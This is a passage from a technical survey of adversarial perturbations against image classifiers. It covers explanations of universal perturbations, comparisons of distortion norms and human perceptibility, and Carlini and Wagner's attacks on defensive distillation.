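If $n$ images have perpendicular normals, their shortest common perturbation is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the one each image needs by itself. For ten thousand images, it is 100 times as long.

A random vector does badly for a similar reason. In a $d$-dimensional space, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length points along any given normal, so to cross the boundary it must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the distance to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. They argue that if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as a random one. But their algorithm needed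 a length of only 2,000, so the orientations must be related.

To check this, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation images and scaled it to length 1, which gives the normal to the decision boundary near that image. They made these normals the columns of a matrix and took its singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the columns each accounts for, and the singular values measure that amount. On CaffeNet the singular values dropped quickly, whereas those of a matrix with random columns dropped slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

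They then compared three kinds of perturbation on CaffeNet, all with an l2 norm of 2,000:

| Perturbation | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 10% |
| Random vector in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | nearly 38% |
| Computed by the universal algorithm | 85% |

The second test used images that had not supplied any of the normals, so the subspace is useful on new images too. The algorithm does better than a random vector from the subspace because it searches the subspace for a good direction. A random vector also points away from a boundary as often as towards it. If each image had only one flat boundary nearby, such vectors could fool the network on at most half of the images on average.

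The normals share a subspace but do not all point the same way. If they did, adding up the images' individual perturbations would give a good universal one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this, and the sum fooled the network on far fewer images than the computed universal perturbation of comparable length.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) gives newer evidence that only a few directions matter to an attack. It derives a small subspace from the network's structure at each input. Removing the part of each perturbation in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. But each input has its own subspace, so the experiment doesn't test whether different images share one.

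### Boundaries that curve the same way

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues formalized the argument about normals as a theorem in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). If every image is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary and all the normals lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, then there is a vector $v$, no longer than $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ (with $e \approx 2.718$), such that for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the images, adding either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label. If the normals lie only roughly in the subspace, the bound on the length of $v$ is larger.

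In the proof, $v$ is a random vector of that length in the subspace. For each image, the probability that adding $v$ or $-v$ moves it across the boundary is at least $1 - \delta$. The expected share of fooled images is therefore also at least $1 - \delta$, and some $v$ must achieve at least this average.

The theorem has to allow a choice between $v$ and $-v$ because an input can cross a flat boundary in only one of these two directions. In a linear classifier with two classes, a perturbation that makes the classifier label cats as dogs also pushes the dogs further from the boundary.

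For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, $m$ is at most $L - 1$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that in deep networks $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed length is large. They conclude that flat boundaries cannot fully explain small universal perturbations. This is weak evidence compared with their experiments, because the theorem gives only an upper bound and shorter perturbations may exist.

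Their second explanation is curvature. An image at distance 1 from a flat boundary never reaches the boundary by moving parallel to it. Suppose instead that the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius 5, whose centre is 4 units behind the image. Moving 3 units to the left or right then reaches the boundary, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this positive curvature.

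Curvature can allow a small common perturbation even when the normals are all perpendicular to each other. With flat boundaries, a thousand images with such normals need a common perturbation of length $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. If the boundaries instead bend like the circle along one shared direction, perpendicular to every normal, a perturbation of length 3 in that direction is enough.

The theorem for curved boundaries again places every image at distance 1 from its boundary, and it assumes a shared subspace with $m$ dimensions. For each direction $v$ in the subspace, consider the flat slice that contains the image, its normal and $v$. The theorem requires that, near the image, the region with the image's label fits inside a disc of diameter $1/\kappa$ in this slice. (The paper describes $1/\kappa$ as the radius, but its inequality gives a disc of that diameter.) A share $\beta$ of the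 directions may break this rule. There is then a perturbation with

$$\|v\|_2 \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

that changes the label of at least a share $1 - \delta - \beta$ of the images. The theorem assumes nothing about how the normals are related.

For the circle of radius 5, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the first term is 3.16, close to the 3 units in the example. The second term accounts for random vectors that point partly away from the boundary. It adds 2.4 when $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and shrinks as the shared subspace gets larger.

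To test whether real networks have such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 100 training images. At the boundary point nearest each image, where two logits are equal, they computed the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the difference between those logits. They kept the part that describes curvature along the boundary, averaged it over the images, and formed the subspace from the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary's average curvature was positive in directions from this subspace, as long as the subspace had few enough dimensions.

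Random vectors from the subspace then fooled the LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm had a similar fooling ratio but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals had lower fooling ratios.

The curvature theory also accounts for several earlier observations. A subspace contains many nearly perpendicular vectors, which fits the five dissimilar perturbations found for GoogLeNet. This also fits the finding that retraining VGG-F on a few fixed patterns had limited benefit, since other vectors in the subspace would still work. The subspaces for different networks also overlap. A LeNet and an NIN had several directions nearly in common, and directions computed on CaffeNet were mostly positively curved on VGG-16.

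However, the 85% result doesn't prove that curvature causes the vulnerability. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that a curved boundary is not generally easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on the distance to the boundary. Curvature helps in the circle example only because it brings the boundary within reach in the shared direction. The directions picked out by the Hessian might have some other property that makes them effective.

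In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for perturbations that move an image to the decision boundary, making each one as short as possible and perpendicular to those already found. They found more than 50 for every CIFAR-10 image they tested, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. Since each image has so many short perturbations that reach the boundary, it is less surprising that different images have some in common.

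They also found that the average curvature near ordinary images tended to be negative in networks with standard training, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image. This does not contradict the 2017 finding, because the 2017 theorem needs positive curvature only in a small shared subspace, not on average over all directions. Every boundary point they measured had directions of both positive and negative curvature.

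Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas, including one by Moosavi-Dezfooli, give wrong values on a sphere, where the true curvature is known. But all the errors they list come from one extra value in the direction perpendicular to the surface. The formulas give the correct curvature along the sphere's surface, so this test gives no reason to reject the 2017 result.

### Directions that disturb a hidden layer

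Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without using decision boundaries at all. They chose a hidden layer and looked for the perturbation that changes its output most, on the assumption that a large disturbance there would carry through to the label. If $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the layer's output at image $x$, a small perturbation $v$ changes that output by about $J(x)v$. They therefore solved

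$$\max_{\|v\|_p = \xi} \; \sum_j \|J(x_j)\,v\|_q^q$$

over a small batch of images. When $p$ and $q$ are both 2, the solution is the first singular vector of the matrix made by stacking the Jacobians on top of one another. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used $p = \infty$, to cap the change to each pixel, and $q = 10$.

The stacked matrix is enormous. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, storing it would take about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids this because it needs only products of the matrix with vectors, which backpropagation can supply. Writing $J$ for the stacked matrix, each step with $p = \infty$ replaces $v$ with

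$$\text{sign}\left(J^\top \psi_q(Jv)\right), \qquad \psi_q(z) = \text{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1},$$

where $\psi_q$ acts on each entry separately. After the last step, they multiply $v$ by 10 to give it the usual l-infinity norm. With a single image, and with the loss in place of the hidden layer, the solution is the fast gradient sign perturbation.

The table shows fooling ratios for the best perturbation from each network, computed from 64 images and tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

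| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The VGG-19 perturbation worked better on the other two networks than their own perturbations did. It came from an early layer and looks like a pattern of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that it transfers because different networks all learn to detect edges, so false edges disturb them all.

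The singular-vector method needs very little data. On VGG-19, it reached a fooling ratio of 56% with 16 images, and about 60% with 32 images in roughly a minute. The original algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%. But the singular-vector method's fooling ratio levelled off at around 63%, well below what the original algorithm had reached with 10,000 images.

These results show that first derivatives alone can reveal a direction to which a network is sensitive on most images, but they don't explain which directions will change the most labels. Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed the largest singular value as a measure of a network's robustness. However, VGG-16 had larger singular values than VGG-19 in all four layers they list for both, and its best perturbation fooled it on fewer images than VGG-19's did.

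*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adapts the idea by adding an l0 constraint, so that the perturbation changes only some of the pixels. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a similar method to neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. It computes the gradient of the loss for many received signals, averages the outer products of these gradients with themselves, and derives a universal direction from the result. The success of such methods outside image recognition would suggest that shared sensitive directions don't depend on properties specific to photographs.

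### The perturbation as a feature

In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed instead that a universal perturbation contains its own features, which the network recognises whatever the image, and that the image acts as background noise.

As evidence, they feed the network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, which gives three lists of 1,000 logits. They compute the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and those for each part, and argue that the part with the higher correlation contributes more to what the network detects. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

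They first tried this on 1,000 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs, using VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two photographs the same label as one of them, and in 96% of those pairs, that photograph's logits had the higher correlation with the sum's logits. Random noise barely affected the logits. Their correlation with the original image's logits was still 0.91 after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

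Universal perturbations behaved more like the dominant photograph than like noise:

| Perturbation | Which part's logits correlate more with those of the sum? |
|---|---|
| Universal, targeted at "sea lion" | The perturbation's, with the image's close to 0 |
| Universal, untargeted | The perturbation's, by a smaller margin |
| Made for one image, targeted or untargeted | The image's |

A perturbation made for one image changes the label even though the network's logits for the perturbation alone have little in common with its logits for the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms the features of the wrong class only in combination with its image, while a universal perturbation already contains them.

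If images are only background, an attacker should be able to compute a targeted universal perturbation from almost any photographs, and this turned out to be largely true. On GoogLeNet, the average fooling ratio over eight target classes was 77.7% with ImageNet images and between 76.4% and 76.8% with three other collections, including one of photographs of places. But plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so the background has to resemble real photographs in some way.

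The feature account fits targeted perturbations best. The perturbations that first needed explaining were untargeted, and the dominance was weaker for those. The account still helps explain why the 2016 perturbations moved most images to a few dominant labels, as one would expect if each perturbation contained strong features of those classes.

### Do the explanations conflict?

In both kinds of explanation, universal perturbations arise from the network rather than from individual images, and a few directions affect the labels of most images. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had already connected the two kinds in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. They repeated the curvature analysis for each class separately, averaging the Hessian at points on that class's boundary reached from images of other classes. They then moved images along the resulting directions and recorded the class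 scores.

An NIN trained on CIFAR-10 classified almost any image as "frog" once the image was moved along one particular direction. The direction looked like a faint diamond pattern and didn't resemble a frog. Directions of negative curvature moved images out of the class, while flat directions should have almost no effect. Directions of high curvature therefore act as class features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that their own explanation doesn't depend on curvature.

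The accounts predict different results when an attacker subtracts a perturbation instead of adding it. If the boundaries are flat, subtracting it should move images away from the boundaries it was meant to push them across. If the boundaries curve around the image, both adding and subtracting should work. The feature account gives no reason to expect the network to recognise the negative of a sea-lion pattern as a sea lion too. Jetley and colleagues found that adding and subtracting the diamond pattern both raised the "frog" score by roughly similar amounts, which favours curvature for the directions they studied. Because they chose those directions for their curvature, the same test on perturbations computed by other methods would be more informative.

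The feature account predicts the success with other photograph collections, but this success is not decisive evidence for it, because photographs of everyday scenes may also lie near boundaries with the same shared normals and curvature as those near ImageNet images. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still says that universal perturbations suggest decision boundaries have shared normals, and separately lists reliance on fragile but predictive features as a cause of adversarial vulnerability in general.

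Jetley and colleagues also conclude that if a network classifies images using the same directions that make it vulnerable, suppressing its response to those directions as a defence must reduce its accuracy somewhat. The universal training of Shafahi and colleagues fits this, since it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. But the loss on CIFAR-10 was small, which suggests that a network can depend much less on these directions and still classify well.

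## How do the distortion measures of the three attacks compare?

The papers that introduced the three attacks report their results in different units. The table shows one main figure from each.

| | DeepFool | Saliency-map attack | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.0019 | 4.02% | 78.9% |
| What it measures | average l2 length of the perturbation, divided by the image's | average share of pixels changed in successful attempts | share of images whose label changes |
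| Goal | any other label | a chosen label | any other label, with one perturbation for all images |
| Limit on size | none | 112 pixels | l-infinity norm of 10 |
| Network and data | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | LeNet, MNIST | GoogLeNet, ImageNet |

These figures can't be ranked because the first two are distortion sizes, which are lower for a stronger attack, while the third is a success rate at a fixed size. The choice of data also matters, since DeepFool's average ranges from 0.0019 on GoogLeNet to 0.20 on the MNIST LeNet, a factor of about 100.

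Difficult images also affect the three measures differently. DeepFool continues until the label changes, so a difficult image raises its average distortion. The saliency-map attack stops after 112 pixels, and its 4.02% average excludes failed attempts. Papernot and colleagues report an average of 4.44% when those are included. For a universal perturbation, a difficult image counts as a failure.

As Shafahi and colleagues point out, a changed label is not always a new error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of ImageNet validation images before any attack. If this also holds for the GoogLeNet in the universal-perturbation experiments, changing 78.9% of the labels creates new errors on at least 47.6% of the images (78.9 − 31.3) and at most 68.7%. The network's remaining accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 52.4%. It would be 52.4% only if the perturbation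 corrected every earlier mistake, which is consistent with the fooling ratio but very unlikely with 1,000 classes. DeepFool also starts from the predicted label, so when the network already misclassifies an image, the perturbation may lead to the correct class.

### Converting one norm into another

Some of the figures become comparable after a conversion. Let $r$ be a perturbation of an image with $n$ values, and let $k = \|r\|_0$ be the number of values it changes. Then

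$$\|r\|_\infty \;\leq\; \|r\|_2 \;\leq\; \sqrt{k}\,\|r\|_\infty \;\leq\; \sqrt{n}\,\|r\|_\infty.$$

The squared l2 norm is a sum with $k$ nonzero terms. Each is at most $\|r\|_\infty^2$, and at least one equals it, which gives the first two inequalities. The l2 norm reaches $\sqrt{k}\,\|r\|_\infty$ when all the changed values change by the same amount.

A successful saliency-map attack on MNIST changed about 32 pixels on average, each by at most 1. A perturbation of 32 pixels has an l2 norm of at most $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$, and one that uses all 112 permitted pixels has a norm of at most 10.6. The actual norm is usually smaller, because a pixel that is already grey can't brighten by the full amount. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the attack on another MNIST network and measured an average l2 norm of 4.33 with 4.7% of the pixels changed, or about 37 pixels, for which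 the bound is 6.1.

A colour ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of this is about 388. An l-infinity cap of 10 therefore allows an l2 norm of up to 10 × 388 = 3,880. The universal experiments also used an l2 cap of 2,000, which is 2,000/388 ≈ 5.2 grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly.

Neither of these caps is simply tighter than the other, though each is about 4% of the average image's norm. The l-infinity cap allows perturbations with almost twice the l2 length that the l2 cap allows. But the l2 cap would let an attacker change 61 values by the full 255 levels, which the l-infinity cap forbids.

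DeepFool's result can be estimated on the same scale. Its average relative distortion on GoogLeNet was 0.0019, and the 2016 paper on universal perturbations gives the average l2 norm of an ImageNet image as about 50,000. Multiplying the two gives a perturbation length of about 95, or a quarter of a grey level per value. This assumes that image norms were measured the same way in both papers, and the product of two averages need not equal the average length.

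Two other figures provide a rough check. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put $\sqrt{n}$ times the l2 norm of the smallest adversarial perturbation at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, which implies a norm of about 52. Xu and colleagues ran DeepFool on MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and measured an l2 norm of 0.726 on a 0 to 1 intensity scale, or 185 on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Perturbation | l2 length | Typical change per value, in grey levels |
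|---|---|---|
| Smallest adversarial perturbation, implied by the 2016 paper | 52 | 0.13 |
| DeepFool on GoogLeNet, estimated from two papers | 95 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool on MobileNet, measured | 185 | 0.48 |
| Universal, l2 cap | 2,000 | 5.2 |
| Universal, l-infinity cap | up to 3,880 | up to 10 |

The typical change here is the l2 length divided by 388. All three single-image figures are below half a grey level. On GoogLeNet, a universal perturbation that changed 82.0% of the labels could be about 20 times as long as DeepFool's average perturbation for one image. This is roughly how much longer a perturbation has to be when the same one is used on every image, although the universal algorithm doesn't look for the shortest one.

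### DeepFool and the saliency-map attack on the same network

Converting between norms gives only bounds, so measuring both attacks in every norm is better. Xu and colleagues did this with 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network. For the targeted attacks in the table, the target was the next class in the data set's list. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 1.

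| Attack | Success | Pixels changed | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, untargeted | 98% | 99.5% | 0.235 | 0.028 |
| Fast gradient sign, untargeted | 85% | 99.7% | 0.863 | 0.016 |
| Saliency-map, targeted | 100% | 7.9% | 4.954 | 0.896 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, targeted | 100% | 76.8% | 0.288 | 0.034 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the norm used to measure distortion. DeepFool produces the smallest perturbations in the l2 norm, the saliency-map attack changes the fewest pixels, and the fast gradient sign method produces perturbations with the smallest l-infinity norm of the four.

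The saliency-map attack's perturbations were 21 times as long as DeepFool's in l2. Most of that gap comes from concentrating the change in a few pixels. The saliency-map attack also had to reach a particular label, which is a harder goal, but this could explain only some of the gap. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack reached the same targets with an average length of 0.288, only slightly more than DeepFool's.

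### What rounding to 8 bits does

An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so if an attacker adds a quarter of a grey level to a value of 120, the file still stores 120. A perturbation that changed every value by a quarter of a level would disappear when the image is saved.

Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding to whole levels doesn't remove them entirely. Suppose the changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.245 levels. About 4% of them are larger than half a level and are rounded to a full level, while the rest become zero. For a linear classifier and the minimal l2 perturbation, the rounded image gets only about 40% of the way to the boundary. DeepFool usually enlarges the perturbation by 2%, which is far too little to make up for this.

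That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the largest changes in DeepFool's perturbations are bigger than a bell curve would produce. On MobileNet, the largest change to any value averaged 0.027 (about 7 grey levels), which is 14 times the typical change. Among 150,528 values drawn from a bell curve, the largest would rarely exceed five times the typical change. Large changes survive rounding, and a change of 0.6 grey levels rounds up to 1, so rounding can occasionally push an image further than the original perturbation did.

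Xu and colleagues tested coarser rounding as a defence against attacks that were not designed to overcome it. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the attacked images.

| Images | No rounding | 5 bits per channel | 4 bits per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, ImageNet | 11% | 21% | 44% |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 40% | 72% |
| Saliency-map, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21% | 23% |

On CIFAR-10, rounding pixel values to four bits undid most of DeepFool's successes but few of the saliency-map attack's, as one would expect, since DeepFool makes smaller changes to individual values. The rounding reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, from 94.8% to 93.1%.

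These results don't show how many DeepFool images would still fool the network after being saved at 8 bits. Every value in an ordinary image is already one of the 256 levels, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. With 5 bits, the levels are about 8 grey levels apart, and an original value may lie close to the point where rounding switches from one level to the next. A change of a quarter of a grey level can then move the rounded value by about 8. The network also gave its wrong labels on DeepFool's ImageNet images with an average confidence of about 80%, which suggests that many of these images were well past the boundary and so harder to restore to the correct label than images only just past it.

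Rounding matters much less for the other two attacks. The saliency-map attack's pure white and black pixels need no rounding. For a universal perturbation, rounding changes each value by at most half a level, which is small compared with changes of 5 or 10 levels. Rounding also doesn't affect DeepFool's use as a measure of robustness, because a network accepts fractional intensities. However, an attacker who has to deliver the image as a file may need a larger perturbation than DeepFool reports.

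### Does a small norm mean that people won't notice?

The digit-naming study of the saliency-map attack and the example pictures of universal perturbations barely test whether a change with a small norm is unnoticeable.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the assumption that an lp norm can match human perception. If one did, each photograph would have a single threshold in that norm. People would notice every perturbation above the threshold and none below it, whatever its pattern.

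The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and ten patterns of change. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could go back to the original at any time. Of the 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all four attention checks. The table shows the median size at which participants noticed the change for each of two patterns, on a pixel-value scale of 0 to 255.

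| Norm | Photograph | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Panda | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | Fast gradient sign noise: 1,068,581 |
| l2 | Macaw | PGD noise: 1,049 | Every value moved equally towards mid-grey: 4,402 |
| l-infinity | Cat | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 3 in l-infinity, 4 in l2 and 120 in l1. The l0 norm also fails, because it doesn't measure how much each value changes.

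Another comparison rules out every other lp norm as a measure of what people notice. In the cat image, one pattern changed the red intensity of 288 scattered pixels, and another changed the red intensity of 288 pixels around the eyes. When both patterns change their values by the same amount, they have the same size in every lp norm. But people noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 levels and the scattered change at a median of 62.

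A larger perturbation can be harder to see. In the panda picture, people noticed a change to the central square at 6 levels, but they noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. The second change is larger under every lp norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

Their thresholds also suggest roughly whether people would notice the three attacks. The noise from projected gradient descent became noticeable on the macaw at about 2 grey levels per value (1,049 divided by the square root of 268,203), and the fast gradient sign noise became noticeable on the panda at about 4. DeepFool's perturbation, estimated at a quarter of a level, is far below both thresholds. The universal perturbations are above both, at about 5 levels under one cap and up to 10 under the other, so people would probably notice many of them when comparing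 the perturbed image with the original. However, a universal perturbation has a different pattern from either kind of noise, and someone who never sees the original may miss it. The saliency-map attack changes pixels by up to 255 levels, and people noticed a change of only 31 levels in 96 scattered pixels on the panda.

The earlier *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated from example pictures that gradient-sign noise becomes visible only at an l-infinity norm of about 15, so a cap of 10 would keep it invisible. It put the threshold for perturbations from the L-BFGS attack at about 100 in the same norm. The estimate of 15 is less reliable than the measurements with 42 people, but the gap between 15 and 100 again suggests that visibility depends on the pattern of the perturbation.

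Similar objections apply to larger changes. *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) studied small MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. According to Sen and colleagues, it found that people could put two altered versions of an image in different categories even when both were equally far from the original. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that closeness in an lp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

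Two images can look the same without being close in lp distance. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value changes by 255, the largest change possible, yet the picture still looks the same. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight rotations and shifts of ordinary photographs. It also argues that a small lp change can alter what people see, for instance by removing an important edge.

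### Are other measures better?

One alternative is to measure colour differences as people see them. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) minimises CIEDE2000, which printers and display makers use to check colour accuracy. A difference below 1 is generally invisible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Unlike the lp norms, this scale has a visibility threshold. However, it compares individual pixels, so an attack has to combine the differences over the whole image.

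Another measure, LPIPS, compares a neural network's responses to the two images. It normalises the outputs of the network's internal layers and weights the differences to fit human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it instead of an lp norm to limit the size of an attack, on the grounds that nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance.

Attackers can fool LPIPS too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) moves an image towards a very different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results look clearly different from the original. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) finds the opposite failure, in which a change that people can't see reverses a metric's ranking of which images are more alike. An lp norm has no trained weights to exploit, and if its limit is one grey level per value,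 no attacker can pass off a very different picture as a close one.

Sen and colleagues' results also partly support the use of norms. They compared measures by how much the thresholds varied across people and patterns, after scaling each measure by the size of the original image. Thresholds varied least under the l3 norm. The other measures were the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, earth mover's distance (which compares the distributions of intensities in two images), structural similarity (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure), and distances in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, and even the l3 thresholds varied considerably.

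Researchers often choose a norm out of habit. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used lp norms. About half of those did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception. Sheatsley and colleagues call the norms increasingly controversial but use l0, l2 and l-infinity because attacks have converged on them. Using the same norms makes results easier to compare, but doesn't show whether people would notice the distortion.

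A norm can still support a claim of invisibility if its limit is low enough to hide even the most noticeable pattern. DeepFool's average perturbation on ImageNet is probably small enough, although its peaks of several grey levels could be visible on a smooth background. A limit of 10 grey levels is too high, since people noticed several of the patterns at smaller changes.

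## How close to minimal were these attacks?

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The simplest way to show that its perturbation is not minimal is to find a shorter one. Proving that it is minimal requires a verifier, a program that can show that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.20 and a verifier rules out any shorter than 0.15, the attack's perturbation is at most a third longer than the minimum.

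Exact verifiers work only on small networks, so most of the evidence on how close DeepFool and the saliency-map attack are to minimal comes from stronger attacks. (The universal algorithm keeps its perturbation within a fixed limit and doesn't try to minimize it.) Carlini and Wagner published three stronger attacks in August 2016, one each for the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

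Like Szegedy and colleagues, they replaced the requirement that the label be $t$ with a penalty. Their l2 attack minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+r), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest other logit, and it disappears once the target catches up. From then on, the attack only has to shorten the perturbation.

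They chose this penalty after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With random targets, it succeeded on every image, and the perturbations had an average l2 length of 3.47. The cross-entropy loss, which earlier attacks had used, also succeeded on every image, but its perturbations averaged 4.35. Three candidates based on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images.

Probabilities cause trouble because they change unevenly. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays near zero for most of the distance and then climbs steeply. The constant $c$ therefore has to be enormous for the attack to make progress at first. Near the boundary, the same $c$ is far too large, and the attack no longer keeps the perturbation short. One of the failing candidates needed an average $c$ of about a million.

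To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner changed the variable. The attack adjusts a number $w_i$ for each pixel and sets

$$x_i + r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

A $w_i$ of 0 gives mid-grey and a $w_i$ of 2 gives 0.98, but no value gives more than 1. If the pixels are clipped inside the objective instead, a pixel that goes past the limit has a zero derivative, so the optimiser can't bring it back. With the best penalty, though, the choice of method made little difference. Clipping the image after every step gave an average length of 3.41, slightly shorter than the average with the change of variable.

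The attack also needs a good value of $c$, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest one that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. In their comparison of penalties, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each. That is 200,000 steps per image, whereas DeepFool usually needs fewer than three iterations. Most of those steps were a precaution, since 1,000 per round usually came within 5% of the final result.

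The other two norms need different methods because their gradients are of little use. For l0, the attack first runs the l2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates how much each pixel's change contributed, freezes the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and runs the l2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the l2 attack fails. The saliency-map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more.

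For l-infinity, a penalty on the largest change affects only one pixel at a time, so the optimiser shrinks one change while another grows, then does the reverse. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$, using $\sum_i \max(|r_i| - \tau, 0)$. Whenever all the changes are below $\tau$, it lowers $\tau$ by 10% and continues.

The table compares these attacks with the earlier ones. The l2 figures are for the easiest target and the l0 figures for a random target. For the saliency-map attack, the table gives the better of its logit and probability versions.

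| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, l2 length | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool, l2 length | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner, changed entries | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| Saliency-map, changed entries | 45 | 58 | too slow to run |

DeepFool's perturbations were therefore at least 1.6, 5 and 2.8 times as long as necessary on average, and the saliency-map attack changed about three to four times as many entries as necessary.

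The factor of 5 on CIFAR-10 is probably not typical. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, and tests by Xu and colleagues on a DenseNet suggest a smaller gap. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.235 in length in those tests, and the Carlini and Wagner attack's averaged 0.288 for a fixed target. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, a random target needed about twice the distance of the easiest one. If the same held for the DenseNet, the easiest target would be about 0.15 away, and DeepFool's perturbations would be about 1.6 times that length.

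In the l-infinity norm, the improvement was small. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples on every data set and norm, but on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method needed a change of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for their attack. On ImageNet, their attack could give an image any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

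### How weak attacks made a defence look sound

The main purpose of these attacks was to test defensive distillation, a defence that some of the saliency-map attack's designers had proposed. It works as follows:

1. Train a network while dividing its logits by a large number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image, still dividing by $T$.
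3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by $T$.
4. Use the second network without dividing.

The defence seemed to work very well. On MNIST, the success rate of the attack used to test it fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

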